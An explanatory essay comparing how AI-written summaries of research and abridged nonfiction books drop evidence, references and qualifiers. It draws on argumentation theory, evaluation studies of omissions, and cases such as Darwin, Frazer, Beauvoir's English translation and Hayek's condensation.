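# Dropped evidence in AI summaries of research, compared with abridged nonfiction

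## What it means for a summary to drop the evidence behind a claim

A summary drops the evidence behind a claim when it states a finding but leaves out the measurements, sources or limits that came with it. The reader then has no way to check the conclusion. Editors who shorten nonfiction books often cut this way, removing footnotes, charts and supporting facts but keeping the author's conclusion. Large language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text to write new text) now write many summaries too. Do they also drop the evidence when they summarise research?

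Nobody appears to have directly compared dropped evidence in AI summaries and abridged nonfiction, so we have to rely on separate studies of editors, scientists and models. Those studies use similar terms for the different things they count, so we need to define the terms first.

### The parts of an argument

Philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) introduced a widely used vocabulary for studying arguments. When a person asserts something and has to defend it, Toulmin calls the assertion the claim. A challenger may ask "What have you got to go on?", and the facts the person offers in reply are the data. If the challenger then asks "How do you get there?", the person needs a general rule that justifies the step from data to claim, rather than more facts. Toulmin calls this rule a warrant.

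In Toulmin's own example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. The warrant has exceptions, so an honest speaker adds a qualifier and says that Harry is *presumably* a British subject. Verheij (2009) describes the two remaining parts in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. The backing shows why the warrant holds (here, the nationality statutes), and the rebuttal is a circumstance that would defeat the conclusion, such as Harry's parents both being aliens. In research writing, it makes sense to count limits of scope such as "in mice" and "in this sample" as qualifiers, along with "may" and "presumably".

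Harry's case has no charts or footnotes, but biomedical papers have plenty of both. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2013) adapts Toulmin's scheme to such papers. In this version, the data are the tables and images, and a description of the method supports them. A reference, by contrast, shows the reader where to find the backing for a statement borrowed from someone else's work. One of the article's examples is a paper on rapamycin, a drug that reversed signs of Alzheimer's disease in genetically engineered mice. The paper cites earlier work to show that the drug blocks a particular biological pathway and that these mice are a reasonable model of the disease. It supports its main claim with its own measurements of treated and untreated mice. A summariser could delete every citation and keep the measurements, or the reverse.

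A reference tells readers where to look for evidence, but sometimes there is none to find. Clark and his co-authors describe an analysis by Greenberg of more than 300 publications on one neuromuscular disorder. Greenberg found that reviews in reputable journals presented statements as facts even though the chain of citations behind them led to no evidence.

*An Argument-Annotated Corpus of Scientific Publications* (Lauscher, Glavaš and Ponzetto, 2018) uses a different definition of evidence, in which a reference counts as data. Annotators labeled the arguments in 40 computer graphics papers. In a pilot with Toulmin's full scheme, two expert annotators found no warrants, backing, qualifiers or rebuttals. The lack of warrants is unsurprising, since Toulmin observed that people appeal to data openly but to warrants only implicitly. The lack of qualifiers is more surprising, because Clark and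 his co-authors hold that scientific claims are almost always heavily hedged. Biomedical papers may hedge more than computer graphics papers do, or the annotators may have treated words like "may" as part of the claim.

In those 40 papers, stretches of data averaged 26 characters and claims about 86, partly because the data were often just a citation or a pointer to a figure. Text that short is easy to leave out of a summary. The annotators could find no support for 94 of the roughly 205 claims in an average paper, though they may have missed support that was far from its claim. A claim that appears without evidence in a summary may therefore have had none in the original, and the only way to tell is to check the source.

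### One passage, shortened four ways

Here is an invented passage of four sentences.

> A short afternoon nap improves older adults' memory for word lists. In our trial, 60 people who napped recalled 14 of 20 words on average, and 60 who stayed awake recalled 11. Okafor's 2019 laboratory study found a similar gap. We tested only healthy volunteers, and only on the day of the nap.

The first sentence states the claim, and the second gives the data, including the sample size. The third reports an earlier finding and cites it. The fourth is a qualifier. The warrant is unstated, as usual, but would be something like "if two similar groups differ only in napping, the nap explains the gap".

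| Element lost | The passage after the cut | What the reader can no longer check or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The third sentence becomes "Earlier laboratory work found a similar gap." The rest stays. | Whether the earlier study exists, and whether it found what the authors report |
| Figure and sample size | "A short afternoon nap improves older adults' memory for word lists, as Okafor's 2019 laboratory study also found. We tested only healthy volunteers, and only on the day of the nap." | How large the benefit was, and how many people the result rests on |
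| Qualifier | The first three sentences stay and the fourth goes. | Whether the benefit extends to people in poor health, or lasts until the next day |
| Claim | The last three sentences stay and the first goes. | What the authors themselves conclude from the numbers |

Some cuts are easier to notice than others. Without the reference, the passage reads almost the same. Without the figure, it still looks well sourced because it names Okafor, but anyone who follows up the name will find Okafor's numbers, not this trial's. A summary might also keep the averages of 14 and 11 but drop the group sizes of 60. The reader then knows the size of the gap but can't tell how easily chance could have produced it. With six people in each group, one person with a good memory would shift the average a lot.

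### Omission and falsehood

An omission is something in the source that the summary lacks. Unlike a falsehood, it doesn't require a statement. Under the account of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a person cannot lie by omission, because lying requires uttering or otherwise expressing something. Similarly, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under one anti-fraud rule over a company's silence unless it makes something the company stated misleading. In the Court's example, repeated in an article on the legal site JD Supra, a child who eats a whole cake and keeps quiet has committed a pure omission, but if he tells his parents he "had dessert", he has told a half-truth.

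Dropping a reference usually leaves the claim as true as it was, but dropping a qualifier makes the claim broader than the authors intended. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations (output that the source does not support), lists "omission of qualifiers" among ten types of hallucination in summaries of financial texts because it turns a tentative claim into a definite one.

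Omissions are also harder to catch because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to inspect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLM judges (language models that score text) detect omissions. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one flaw, either a removed fact or added or altered content. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. In a separate study they cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors, so the weakness seems specific to the machine judges. Passing an automatic error check is therefore poor evidence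 that a summary has kept the support for its claims.

In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) had eight language models summarise the same 40 computer graphics papers, then checked the summaries for facts from the sentences that human annotators had rated most relevant to a summary. Between 33% and 50% of those facts were missing, depending on the model and the judge, while only 0.2% to 1.3% were wrong. The models were small even for their time, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and these rates will not carry over to the best current systems. Omissions may still be more common than errors, however. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report that evaluations of model-written summaries of patient records now find omission to be the most common failure.

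Omission is not a fault in itself, since a 200-word summary of a 6,000-word paper has to leave out nearly all of it. Fox and his co-authors grant that a concise clinical note can legitimately lack facts that came up in the consultation. The pattern at issue is the loss of a larger share of a paper's evidence than of its claims. Evidence can be counted in units, meaning separable pieces of support such as a result, a chart, an example or a reference. If a paper makes 10 claims and backs them with 40 evidence units, a summary with 5 of the claims and 20 of the units keeps half of each, so its losses are proportionate. A summary with the same number of claims but only 4 of the units keeps half the claims and a tenth of the evidence.

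### How a language model writes a summary

In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) distinguish extractive from abstractive summarisation. Extractive summarisation selects the most important parts of the source and assembles them. Abstractive summarisation produces new text that need not appear in the source. Abridging a book is much like extractive summarisation, since most of the remaining words are the author's own, whereas language models normally produce abstractive summaries.

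The model takes in the source together with an instruction to summarise it. It then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come first, picks one, and repeats the process for the next token with the first one now in view. If X is the source and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the tokens of a summary S, the probability of the whole summary is

P(S | X) = p(s₁ | X) × p(s₂ | X, s₁) × p(s₃ | X, s₁, s₂) × …

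The model writes new text instead of deleting passages or footnotes from the paper, though it may copy a sentence word for word. This leaves no list of cuts, so a researcher who wants to know what is missing has to compare the meaning of two differently worded texts. Rewording can also change a claim when nothing is visibly missing. For example, changing "People who napped recalled more words" to "napping improves memory" turns a result from one trial into a general claim.

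Researchers who evaluate such summaries mostly measure either faithfulness, the share of a summary's statements that its source supports, or coverage, the share of the source's important content that appears in the summary. Statisticians would call these precision and recall. Suppose a reader lists eight important points in a paper, and a summary makes four statements, each matching a different point. Its faithfulness is 100% and its coverage is 50%. If the summary also included an invented fifth statement, its faithfulness would fall to 80% and its coverage would stay at 50%.

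Both measures have weaknesses. A summary consisting only of the nap passage's opening sentence would pass most faithfulness checks because that sentence appears verbatim in the source, even though the authors restricted it three sentences later. Coverage depends on a judgment about what is important, and that judgment is unreliable. When Fox and his co-authors had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric and a different pair of models, agreement was 0.66. Coverage also rises with length (a copy of the whole paper would score 100% on both measures), so it allows a fair comparison only between summaries of similar size. A single coverage figure for a whole summary can also hide an imbalance between claims and evidence, unless someone calculates coverage separately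 for each.

### Three predictions

The reference prediction is that if models behave like the editors, their summaries should lose references first, before figures and examples and well before claims. Summaries that kept their citations but dropped the results behind them would count against it. The test is fair only if the source had references and the instructions left room for them, since a model told to omit citations would leave them out anyway.

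The data prediction is that summaries lose supporting data at a higher rate than the claims the data support. A summary with few numbers does not confirm this, because it may have dropped claims at the same rate. Equal rates of loss would count against the prediction, and a model that kept the data but dropped the claims would count against it more strongly.

The strength prediction is that a claim kept in the summary will read at least as strongly as it did in the source. A model that copied every claim exactly would satisfy this prediction. Consistent weakening would count against it, for example if summaries added "may" or "in this sample" where the source had neither. Strengthened claims would be better evidence for the prediction than unchanged ones, because copying can't explain them.

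The three do not always occur together. "Napping improves memory, according to Okafor's 2019 study" has a reference but no data or limits. "A nap may help healthy older adults to remember things later the same day" has lost the reference and every number, yet it is more cautious than the authors' first sentence. "Nappers recalled 14 words and the others 11, so naps improve memory" keeps the central figures but overstates what they support. A study that confirms one prediction therefore leaves the other two open. If researchers count citations as data, as Lauscher and her co-authors did, even lost references and lost data are hard to tell apart, because a summary that lost all its citations could get the same score as one that lost as many results.

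## What editors cut from nonfiction books

All three predictions assume that editors cut evidence and keep conclusions. One way to check is to read prefaces, where authors and editors sometimes explain what they cut. But people tend to describe their own cuts kindly, so a scholar's list of the differences between the full and abridged texts is better evidence. A handful of well-known books have either such a preface or such a list.

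### Darwin's "abstract"

Charles Darwin called *On the Origin of Species* (1859) an abstract of a much longer work he had spent years on. He explains that he published the abstract first because the full work needed two or three more years, his health was poor, and Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist in the Malay archipelago, had reached almost the same conclusions. In his *Introduction to On the Origin of Species*, Darwin apologises that he cannot give "references and authorities" for his statements and "must trust to the reader reposing some confidence in my accuracy". He offers his general conclusions "with a few facts in illustration", and accepts that he will have to publish all the facts, with references, later.

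Darwin's *Origin of Species* contains more than "a few facts". *Darwin's Origin of species, first edition (1859)*, by Chancellor and van Wyhe, goes through the book chapter by chapter and describes a ten-page essay on domestic pigeons and detailed discussions of cuckoos, slave-making ants and honeycomb. The book's only illustration is a fold-out diagram of species branching over time. Darwin picked those three instincts from the many he could have used, so he kept a sample of his facts, but he left out references in general. He also kept an important limit on his main claim, describing natural selection as the "main but not exclusive means of modification".

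Darwin Online's *Origin of Species* compares the wording of six editions, from 1859 to 1872. In the last, Darwin changed "two or three more years" to "many more years", but he still called the book an abstract and apologised for the missing references.

### Frazer's twelve volumes in one

The anthropologist James George Frazer's study of magic and religion, *The Golden Bough*, had grown from two volumes to twelve when he published a one-volume version for a wider public in 1922. In the preface, reprinted in a 2020 reissue, he says he kept his "leading principles", with enough evidence "to illustrate them clearly", and most of the original wording. He cut all the notes, "and with them all exact references to my authorities", which he explains let him keep as much of the text as possible. Readers who want the source of a statement must go to the larger work.

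This fits the prediction about references. Frazer had a fixed amount of space and used some of it for examples but none for references. A contemporary notice of *The Golden Bough* (1923) lists an "Abridged edition" of 756 pages. Reducing twelve volumes to one also meant cutting most of the text, although the type was small and the page counts can't be compared exactly.

In the opening chapter of the shortened book, Frazer still credits Ovid with a description of the stream at Nemi and quotes the ancient commentator Servius on a minor god, but he no longer gives the references readers would need to check either passage. He still warns that his explanation of the priesthood at Nemi "can never amount to demonstration", and in the preface he promises to abandon it if someone suggests a better one.

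The preface, however, has footnotes. In it, Frazer describes evidence that had reached him since the last full edition, such as accounts of the Khazars of southern Russia putting their kings to death, and he gives full references. Presumably he did so because readers couldn't find this material in the twelve volumes. This suggests he thought he could omit references only when readers could find them elsewhere.

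Frazer also says that he has not "altered the views" of the full edition, but he may have left some out. The bookseller World of Books advertises a later abridgement of *The Golden Bough* as one that "restores Frazer's bolder theories", including his speculations on the Crucifixion. If so, the 1922 version lost the most contentious claims along with the evidence. Anyone selling a rival edition has a reason to make the old one sound timid, but the two descriptions could both be accurate, since Frazer could omit a view without altering it.

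An abridgement for a different audience can instead keep the evidence and cut the claims. Temple's *A Sad Story of a Golden Bough* describes the children's version that Frazer's wife Lilly published in 1924, which omitted all the theory and kept the folk tales, which were in effect Frazer's data. Temple, who later made an illustrated abridgement of Frazer, did the more usual thing and dropped the footnotes when he condensed Joseph Needham's enormous work on Chinese science into a single volume.

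### The English *Second Sex*

Simone de Beauvoir's *Le deuxième sexe* (1949) is a philosophical study of women's position, in two volumes and 972 pages. In 1953, the New York publisher Alfred A. Knopf released an English translation by the zoologist Howard Parshley. The first published account of what the translation left out appeared thirty years later.

In 1983, the philosopher Margaret Simons estimated how much Howard Parshley's English translation of Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* left out. Bogic (2009) describes her method in *Rehabilitating Howard M. Parshley*. Simons counted the words on pages that Parshley had translated in full, calculated how many English pages each French page should fill, and predicted the length of each chapter. Where a chapter fell far short, she compared the two texts to find the gaps. She put the total loss at 10% to 15%. The literary scholar Toril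 Moi later gave the figure as 145 of the 972 pages, or almost 15%, in a review that Dempsey quotes at length in *The publisher and the translation*. Simons's method would catch missing pages more reliably than trimmed phrases, so it may have missed some smaller condensations.

The cuts were uneven. One history chapter lost half its text and another a quarter, and the names of 78 women disappeared from the book. The second volume lost about 60 pages, including 35 from the chapter "The Married Woman", which was cut by almost half. Beauvoir argues in that chapter that marriage annihilates a woman, and her main illustration is the journals of Sophie Tolstoy, the novelist's wife. Parshley removed most of the quotations from the journals but kept a passage from an Edith Wharton novel about a young man's doubts before his wedding.

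Beauvoir also drew on case studies by the psychiatrist Wilhelm Stekel. Meryl Altman, another of the scholars Bogic discusses, found that Parshley omitted five of the cases and shortened seven, often putting a sentence or two of summary in their place. He kept only one of nine direct quotations from Stekel in full. Moi noticed that he also replaced quotations with summaries elsewhere. Readers of these summaries get an assertion about the evidence without the evidence itself.

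Critics mostly blamed Parshley for the cuts, but Bogic disagreed after reading more than a hundred letters between Parshley and the Knopf firm. Alfred Knopf raised the question of cuts in the letter telling Parshley that the firm had bought the rights. Parshley searched the second volume for material to remove and reported that he could not obey the instruction to "cut, slash" without losing valuable and interesting material. The editor-in-chief, Harold Strauss, kept asking for more cuts.

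In the spring of 1951, Strauss and Parshley had their best argument, over chapters in which Beauvoir examines how male writers portray women. Strauss wanted to cut the ones on Paul Claudel and André Breton to a page or two each, chiefly by removing detailed references to the writers' characters. Parshley answered that he had known little of Breton or Claudel before he read the book, and now felt acquainted with them. He defended the quotations by asking, "How else could one give an equally valid notion of their attitudes?"

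Strauss replied that quotations help only readers who already know the work, and that American readers would accept Beauvoir's general statements about these authors as valid. He cited an old editorial complaint about manuscripts so detailed that nobody can see the truth for the facts, and added that here "the quotations are the facts, and they definitely obscure the truth". This is the clearest statement of the editors' habit in any of these cases, because Strauss wanted to cut the facts in order to make the conclusion easier to see. Darwin had also asked readers to take his word for things, but he called it an imperfection. Parshley seems to have had the better case, because someone who has never read Claudel can't check Beauvoir's account from memory and has only the quotations as evidence. The argument over the two chapters ran into the next year, but Parshley won and both stayed.

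Beauvoir had accepted most of the cuts on Parshley's first list, but she asked him to spare the detailed studies in the historical part because, she wrote, only they could make her account convincing and alive. By May 1951 Parshley had admitted to Blanche Knopf, the publishing firm's vice-president, that he had trimmed passages and cut quotations without Beauvoir's approval. He said it would be difficult to disentangle all the cuts, so even a human translator could lose track of what he had left out.

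### What the cuts did to Beauvoir's argument

When Simons's findings led to calls for a new translation, Knopf's senior editor Ashbel Green replied in 1988 that the abridgement in no way diluted the impact of Beauvoir's thesis. He was arguably right if "thesis" means the book's central idea, but some individual claims became stronger and others weaker. The philosopher Nancy Bauer, reviewing the later translation of *The Second Sex* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Beauvoir wrote that women's condition had so far made it impossible for a woman to become a genius, which Parshley changed to "practically impossible". Bauer regards this change as typical of him and thinks the starkness of the original matters to Beauvoir's view.

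Moi gives an example of a translation error that broadened a claim instead of weakening it. Beauvoir wrote that it was almost impossible, at present, for a woman to take on motherhood in complete freedom. Parshley mistook the French *actuellement* ("at present") for "actually", which removed the time limit and made the sentence sound like an objection to motherhood altogether. Neither this error nor the earlier one saved any space, so they are weak evidence about abridgement.

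The missing material had more effect on how readers saw the author. Moi observes that hostile critics could accuse Beauvoir of being uninterested in women, which even a quick reading of the French would refute. Elizabeth Fallaize, who went through the cuts to "The Married Woman", thinks they probably led the sociologist Ann Oakley to believe that Beauvoir had paid little attention to housework. This is a guess about one reader and is hard to test, but it points to a problem that Green's defence overlooks, which is that readers can get the whole thesis and still conclude that the author never did the research.

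### Condensed books and summary apps

*Reader's Digest* cut much more heavily when it condensed *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek's warning against central planning, to about 20 pages in April 1945. The condensed version dropped much of the intellectual history of socialism and emphasized the danger that planning posed to democracy. According to Chicago Reference's page on *The Road to Serfdom*, the full book had sold more than 30,000 copies within six months, and the Book-of-the-Month Club then distributed the condensed edition to more than 600,000 readers.

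The *Reader's Digest* condensation of *The Road to Serfdom* may have changed what readers thought Hayek believed. According to the blog post *Condensed Hayek* (2012), Angus Burgin argues in *The Great Persuasion*, his history of free-market ideas, that Hayek was less of a free-market purist than his reputation suggests, and that the reputation came partly from how the magazine's conservative editors condensed the book while he was out of the country. This fits the prediction that condensing makes claims stronger better than anything in the Darwin or Frazer abridgments, but it is a historian's judgment rather than a count of lost qualifiers. Hayek himself was apparently content. John Blundell, who ran the Institute of Economic Affairs, recalled that Hayek had thought the book impossible to condense but always praised the editors' work.

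Authors seem to have rarely objected. Bluemel, in *Too Long; Didn't Read*, quotes a 1987 interview in which Barbara Morgan, editor-in-chief of the company's condensed books, said that 700 condensations had not brought one complaint from an author. Some even preferred the short version. But many of those books were novels, which had no data to lose. An author's satisfaction is also a weak test, because the author already knows what the evidence was, while a new reader can't tell that any is missing.

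Bluemel explains that several *Reader's Digest* editors went through a text in turn, sometimes cutting a single word at a time, and added nothing. Blinkist, an app that offers 15-minute versions of nonfiction books, paraphrases instead. In 2019 it had 11 million subscribers and its editors were all human. Its summaries don't imitate the author's voice. It promises "key insights", which suggests claims without evidence, but Bluemel doesn't compare the summaries with the books. She also worries that once the author's voice is treated as disposable, readers may find it harder to tell an opinion from a fact. "Hayek argues that planning leads to tyranny" leaves out his evidence but tells readers whose view it is. Shortening it to "Planning leads to tyranny" removes the attribution too.

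### Notes that move to the back

Editors can also move evidence out of the main text and into endnotes. *In Defense of "Trailing Phrase Notes" (Whatever Those Are)*, by science writer Mooney, describes how this happened to *Unscientific America*, a book he co-wrote. The authors and their publisher cut the main text from around 70,000 words to about 40,000 and moved much of the cut material into endnotes. The text has no note numbers. Instead, each endnote begins with a page number and a few words from the sentence it supports, so readers have to turn to the back to find out whether a sentence has a note.

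The physicist Chad Orzel complained that Mooney's book had no numbers in the text pointing to its notes. The notes ran to 65 pages, nearly half the length of the main text, and Orzel found them critical to appreciating it. Mooney replied that people browsing in a bookshop may see superscript numbers and take the book for a dense academic one. He also wanted a lean text that people could read with pleasure. He concedes that the format is not ideal and suggests that it would be better to hyperlink every supported phrase to its note.

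Material in the notes doesn't strictly count as omitted, but most readers of the main text would not know the difference, and a reviewer who compared only the chapters would record a loss of about 43%. The case also complicates the idea that material is cut in a fixed order. Mooney and his publisher moved the references to the notes to keep the page clean, and moved some of the substance there to keep the main text short.

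### Why editors cut, and whether a notice is enough

Length and money explain much of the cutting. Moi thinks Knopf ordered the cuts to save money and keep the price down. The publisher's description of the new translation, quoted in *Uncovering the Hidden Actors with the Help of Latour* (Bogic, 2010), promises to reinstate more than seventy historical women whom the old version had cut "due to length".

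An editor working to a page limit still needs some idea of the reader to decide what to cut. Strauss pictured an "average American reader" who did not know French poets, would resent detail and would believe Beauvoir without it. Mooney pictured someone browsing the book who could be put off by a superscript. Frazer wrote for "a wider circle of readers", most of whom would presumably never look up a source. These were guesses, and Parshley offered himself as a counterexample to Strauss's. Strauss conceded that an American who studied the text that closely would probably benefit from the quotations, but said that few would and that many would find them an unnecessary burden.

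Editors can argue that a cut does little harm if they announce it and tell readers where to find the rest. Frazer's abridgement is the best example. Its title page called the book abridged, its preface specified what was missing, and the full twelve volumes, with a complete bibliography, were there for anyone who could get to them. The Institute of Economic Affairs reprint of *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1999) is just as open, with "condensed version" on its cover.

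The defence depends on readers being told about the cuts and being able to consult a fuller text, and other books did not clearly meet both conditions. Darwin fully announced his omissions but had no finished larger book to send people to. Beauvoir's readers could in theory consult the original, but those who needed the translation couldn't read French. It is also unclear whether they were properly told about the cuts. Beauvoir agreed to the extra cuts on condition that the book include a statement describing it as slightly adapted for the American public and relieving her of responsibility. Parshley and Blanche Knopf called relieving her of responsibility ridiculous and refused. Strauss was satisfied that a paragraph in Parshley's preface covered the changes. Moi calls the cuts "unannounced", and Bauer complains that the text had no annotations or signposts to show where they fell.

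These descriptions are compatible, because a reader of the preface could learn that Parshley had condensed the book without learning that half of a particular history chapter was missing. A general warning like this gives readers a slight reason to doubt every page but doesn't help them assess any particular one. Even with a good notice, readers learn only that evidence exists elsewhere, and they still can't judge the claim they are reading. The Hayek figures suggest that a short version can quickly reach far more people than the full one. The defence works well for a scholar with a library, but much less well for people who read only the short version, who are its main audience.

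### How regular the habit is

| Book | How much went | What kind of evidence | Effect on the conclusion | Notice to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, *Origin* | Unknown; an abstract of an unfinished work | References; many of the facts | Main limit kept | Full, but no complete version to consult |
| Frazer, *The Golden Bough* | Most of twelve volumes | All notes and exact references; many examples | Views unaltered, by his account; perhaps some bold theories gone | Full, with a pointer to the larger work |
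| Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 10% to 15% | Quotations, case studies, historical lives | Thesis kept; single claims both softened and broadened | General at best, with no marks in the text |
| Hayek, *The Road to Serfdom* | Nearly all, in about 20 pages | Intellectual history | More purist, by Burgin's account | Labelled as condensed |
| Mooney's *Unscientific America* | About 43% of the main text, much of it moved | Note numbers; supporting and additional material | No reported change | Notes at the back, unmarked in the text |

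Abridgment affects references most, which fits the first prediction. Darwin and Frazer both dropped them while keeping a selection of facts, and Mooney's readers have to search for them. Nobody has counted the references lost from Beauvoir or Hayek, so those two books are not evidence for or against the prediction.

The data prediction is hard to settle. Everyone who compared the two versions of *The Second Sex* listed missing evidence, but most of a long nonfiction book is evidence, so even random cuts would remove mostly examples. Parshley's cuts were clearly not random, since they fell so heavily on a few chapters and on quotations. But to show that he removed evidence at a higher rate than claims, someone would have to count both, and Simons counted pages instead.

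The prediction that abridgment makes claims sound stronger has the least support. Only the Hayek condensation seems to have made an author sound more absolute overall, and its editors had political sympathies of their own. Darwin and Frazer kept their caveats when they shortened their own books, perhaps because overclaiming could have damaged their reputations.

These books are not a random sample, because they are famous and their cuts are on record only where the author admitted them or a scholar objected angrily. Nobody would have a reason to write about an abridgement that kept its footnotes, so these cases probably make cutting evidence look more common than it is.

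They also leave out censorship, which has a different aim. Franco's regime in Spain banned Beauvoir's book to keep her conclusions from readers, whereas Knopf wanted to sell them. The distinction is not always clear. Simons accused Parshley of "sexist selecting" because he tended to cut accounts of women's suffering and keep the parallel passages about men, although she doubted there was a plot. If she is right about the pattern, the need to save pages cannot explain it. In popular editions by editors with no such leanings, dropping the references seems close to standard practice, and cutting some of the examples seems common. Whether the claim ends up stronger seems to depend on the editor.

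## What abstracts, press releases and news reports leave out

Famous books show what editors can cut, but not how often they cut it. Omissions are easier to count in research papers, because people shorten thousands of them every year in the same few ways. Researchers write an abstract, the short summary at the top of the paper. Their university or the journal may issue a press release, and journalists may write news stories from it. Most counts of what gets left out come from medicine, where doctors and patients may act on the short version.

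### What authors leave out of their own abstracts

*Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles* (Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister, 1999) checked every piece of information in 264 abstracts against the articles they summarized, using 44 articles from each of six leading medical journals. In 104 of the abstracts (39%), something either contradicted the article or did not appear in it. The rate ranged from 18% to 68% across the journals. Many of the discrepancies were minor, but one abstract put 15-year survival at 48% when the figure in the article was 58%.

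These are errors, and Pitkin and colleagues point out that they did not design their study to show whether an article's important information reaches the abstract. Their "omissions" are data that appear in the abstract but not in the article. In *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017) reviewed 17 comparisons, including Pitkin's, and found that the median rate of inconsistency was also 39%. However, eleven of the 17 used conference abstracts, and a study can change between the conference and the journal.

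Better evidence on omissions comes from studies in several specialties that score abstracts against CONSORT for Abstracts, a checklist of what the abstract of a randomised trial (one that assigns patients to treatments by chance) should report. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* (2025) found that every abstract gave the trial's objectives and an appropriate interpretation of the results, but only 42% described the design. *The reporting quality and spin of randomized controlled trials of endometriosis pain* (2024) found only three items that more than 95% of abstracts reported adequately: objectives, interventions and conclusions. About 30% of the 302 abstracts in *Evaluation of Reporting Quality of Glaucoma Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts* (2024) mentioned adverse effects.

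An abstract can report a study's numbers but leave out how the study was designed. *Assessing the reporting quality of pediatric neuro-oncology protocols, abstracts, and trials* (2024) found that all 68 abstracts of children's brain tumour trials reported the size of the effect and the precision of the estimate, but fewer than half adequately described the design. An abstract of the invented nap trial might therefore keep the averages of 14 and 11 words but not explain how the researchers decided who napped. If people chose for themselves, the nappers may already have differed from the others, and the claim would not follow from the averages.

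Journal abstracts rarely contain citations, so references are usually dropped first. This only weakly supports the prediction about references, because convention excludes them whatever the author prefers.

### Spin

Unlike Darwin and Frazer, who kept their caveats when they shortened their own work, medical researchers often drop theirs. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 72 trials in which the treatment made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. They looked for "spin", meaning reporting that presents the treatment as beneficial anyway or distracts readers from the nonsignificant result. They found it in 58% of the abstracts' conclusions, compared with 50% of the conclusions in the main text, 43% of the discussions and 29% of the results sections.

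Newer counts of spin vary widely. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (2023) found it in 40 of 51 abstracts with a nonsignificant main outcome (78%). *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 25 of 71 trials (35%). The most common form in the myeloma trials was optimistic wording, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

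It is also unclear whether abstracts are worse than the papers they summarise. Among the 93 heart trials in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019), 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts had spin in at least one section, while 28% of abstracts and 19% of main texts had it in every section. Neither comparison is fair, because main texts have more sections, which makes them more likely to have spin in at least one and less likely to have it in all of them. All of these trials except some of the myeloma ones had a disappointing main result, which is when authors have most reason to spin, so the rates probably don't apply to abstracts in general.

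### What press releases add and remove

The physicians Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz examined 127 press releases from seven medical journals in *Press releases* (2002). Of these, 65% gave the main effect in numbers and 23% noted any limitations of the study. They also checked whether releases that compared groups gave the base rate, which is how common the outcome was without the treatment. Without the base rate, a reader can't tell whether a drug that "halves the risk" cuts it from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

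Their own abstract gives 26 out of 58 releases as 55%, although 26 is 45% of 58. This is the kind of discrepancy Pitkin looked for. The university's press release about the study, *Medical Press Releases May Exaggerate Results and Fail To Include Study Limitations* (Dartmouth Medical School, 2002), repeats the figure and doesn't mention any of the study's limitations.

Universities did no better than journals at including cautions. *Press Releases by Academic Medical Centers* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009) analysed 200 releases from 20 American medical centres. Among the 95 about original research on people, 77% gave the number of participants and 66% put the result in numbers. Another 64 releases claimed that animal or laboratory work was relevant to human health, but only six of them warned that the results might not carry over to people. All 20 centres asked the researchers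 to approve the releases, so press officers were not solely to blame.

Only 12% of those releases gave access to the full scientific report. This is one of the few counts of anything like a reference, and it suggests that pointers to the source are left out more often than numbers are.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) measured exaggeration by comparing 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. For studies that found only a correlation, they graded each text's main claim on a seven-level scale. From weakest to strongest, the levels included "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" and "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They counted a press release as exaggerated if its claim ranked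 higher than the strongest one in the paper's abstract or discussion. They made similar comparisons for health advice and for conclusions about humans drawn from animals, cells or simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, when the release did | News that exaggerated, when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
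| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

This is better evidence for the strength prediction than anything in the book cases, because Sumner and his co-authors checked each claim against its source. But about two thirds of the releases on correlational studies contained no exaggeration. The team took each release's main claim from its title and first two sentences, where writers may make their strongest claims. But some of the papers probably contained exaggeration already, which the comparison would miss.

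Exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage, so press officers may have had little to gain from exaggerating. The habit may also be changeable. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) reports that the rate of exaggerated causal claims in press releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner's paper had received wide publicity. The researchers warn that the drop may have had other causes or been due to chance.

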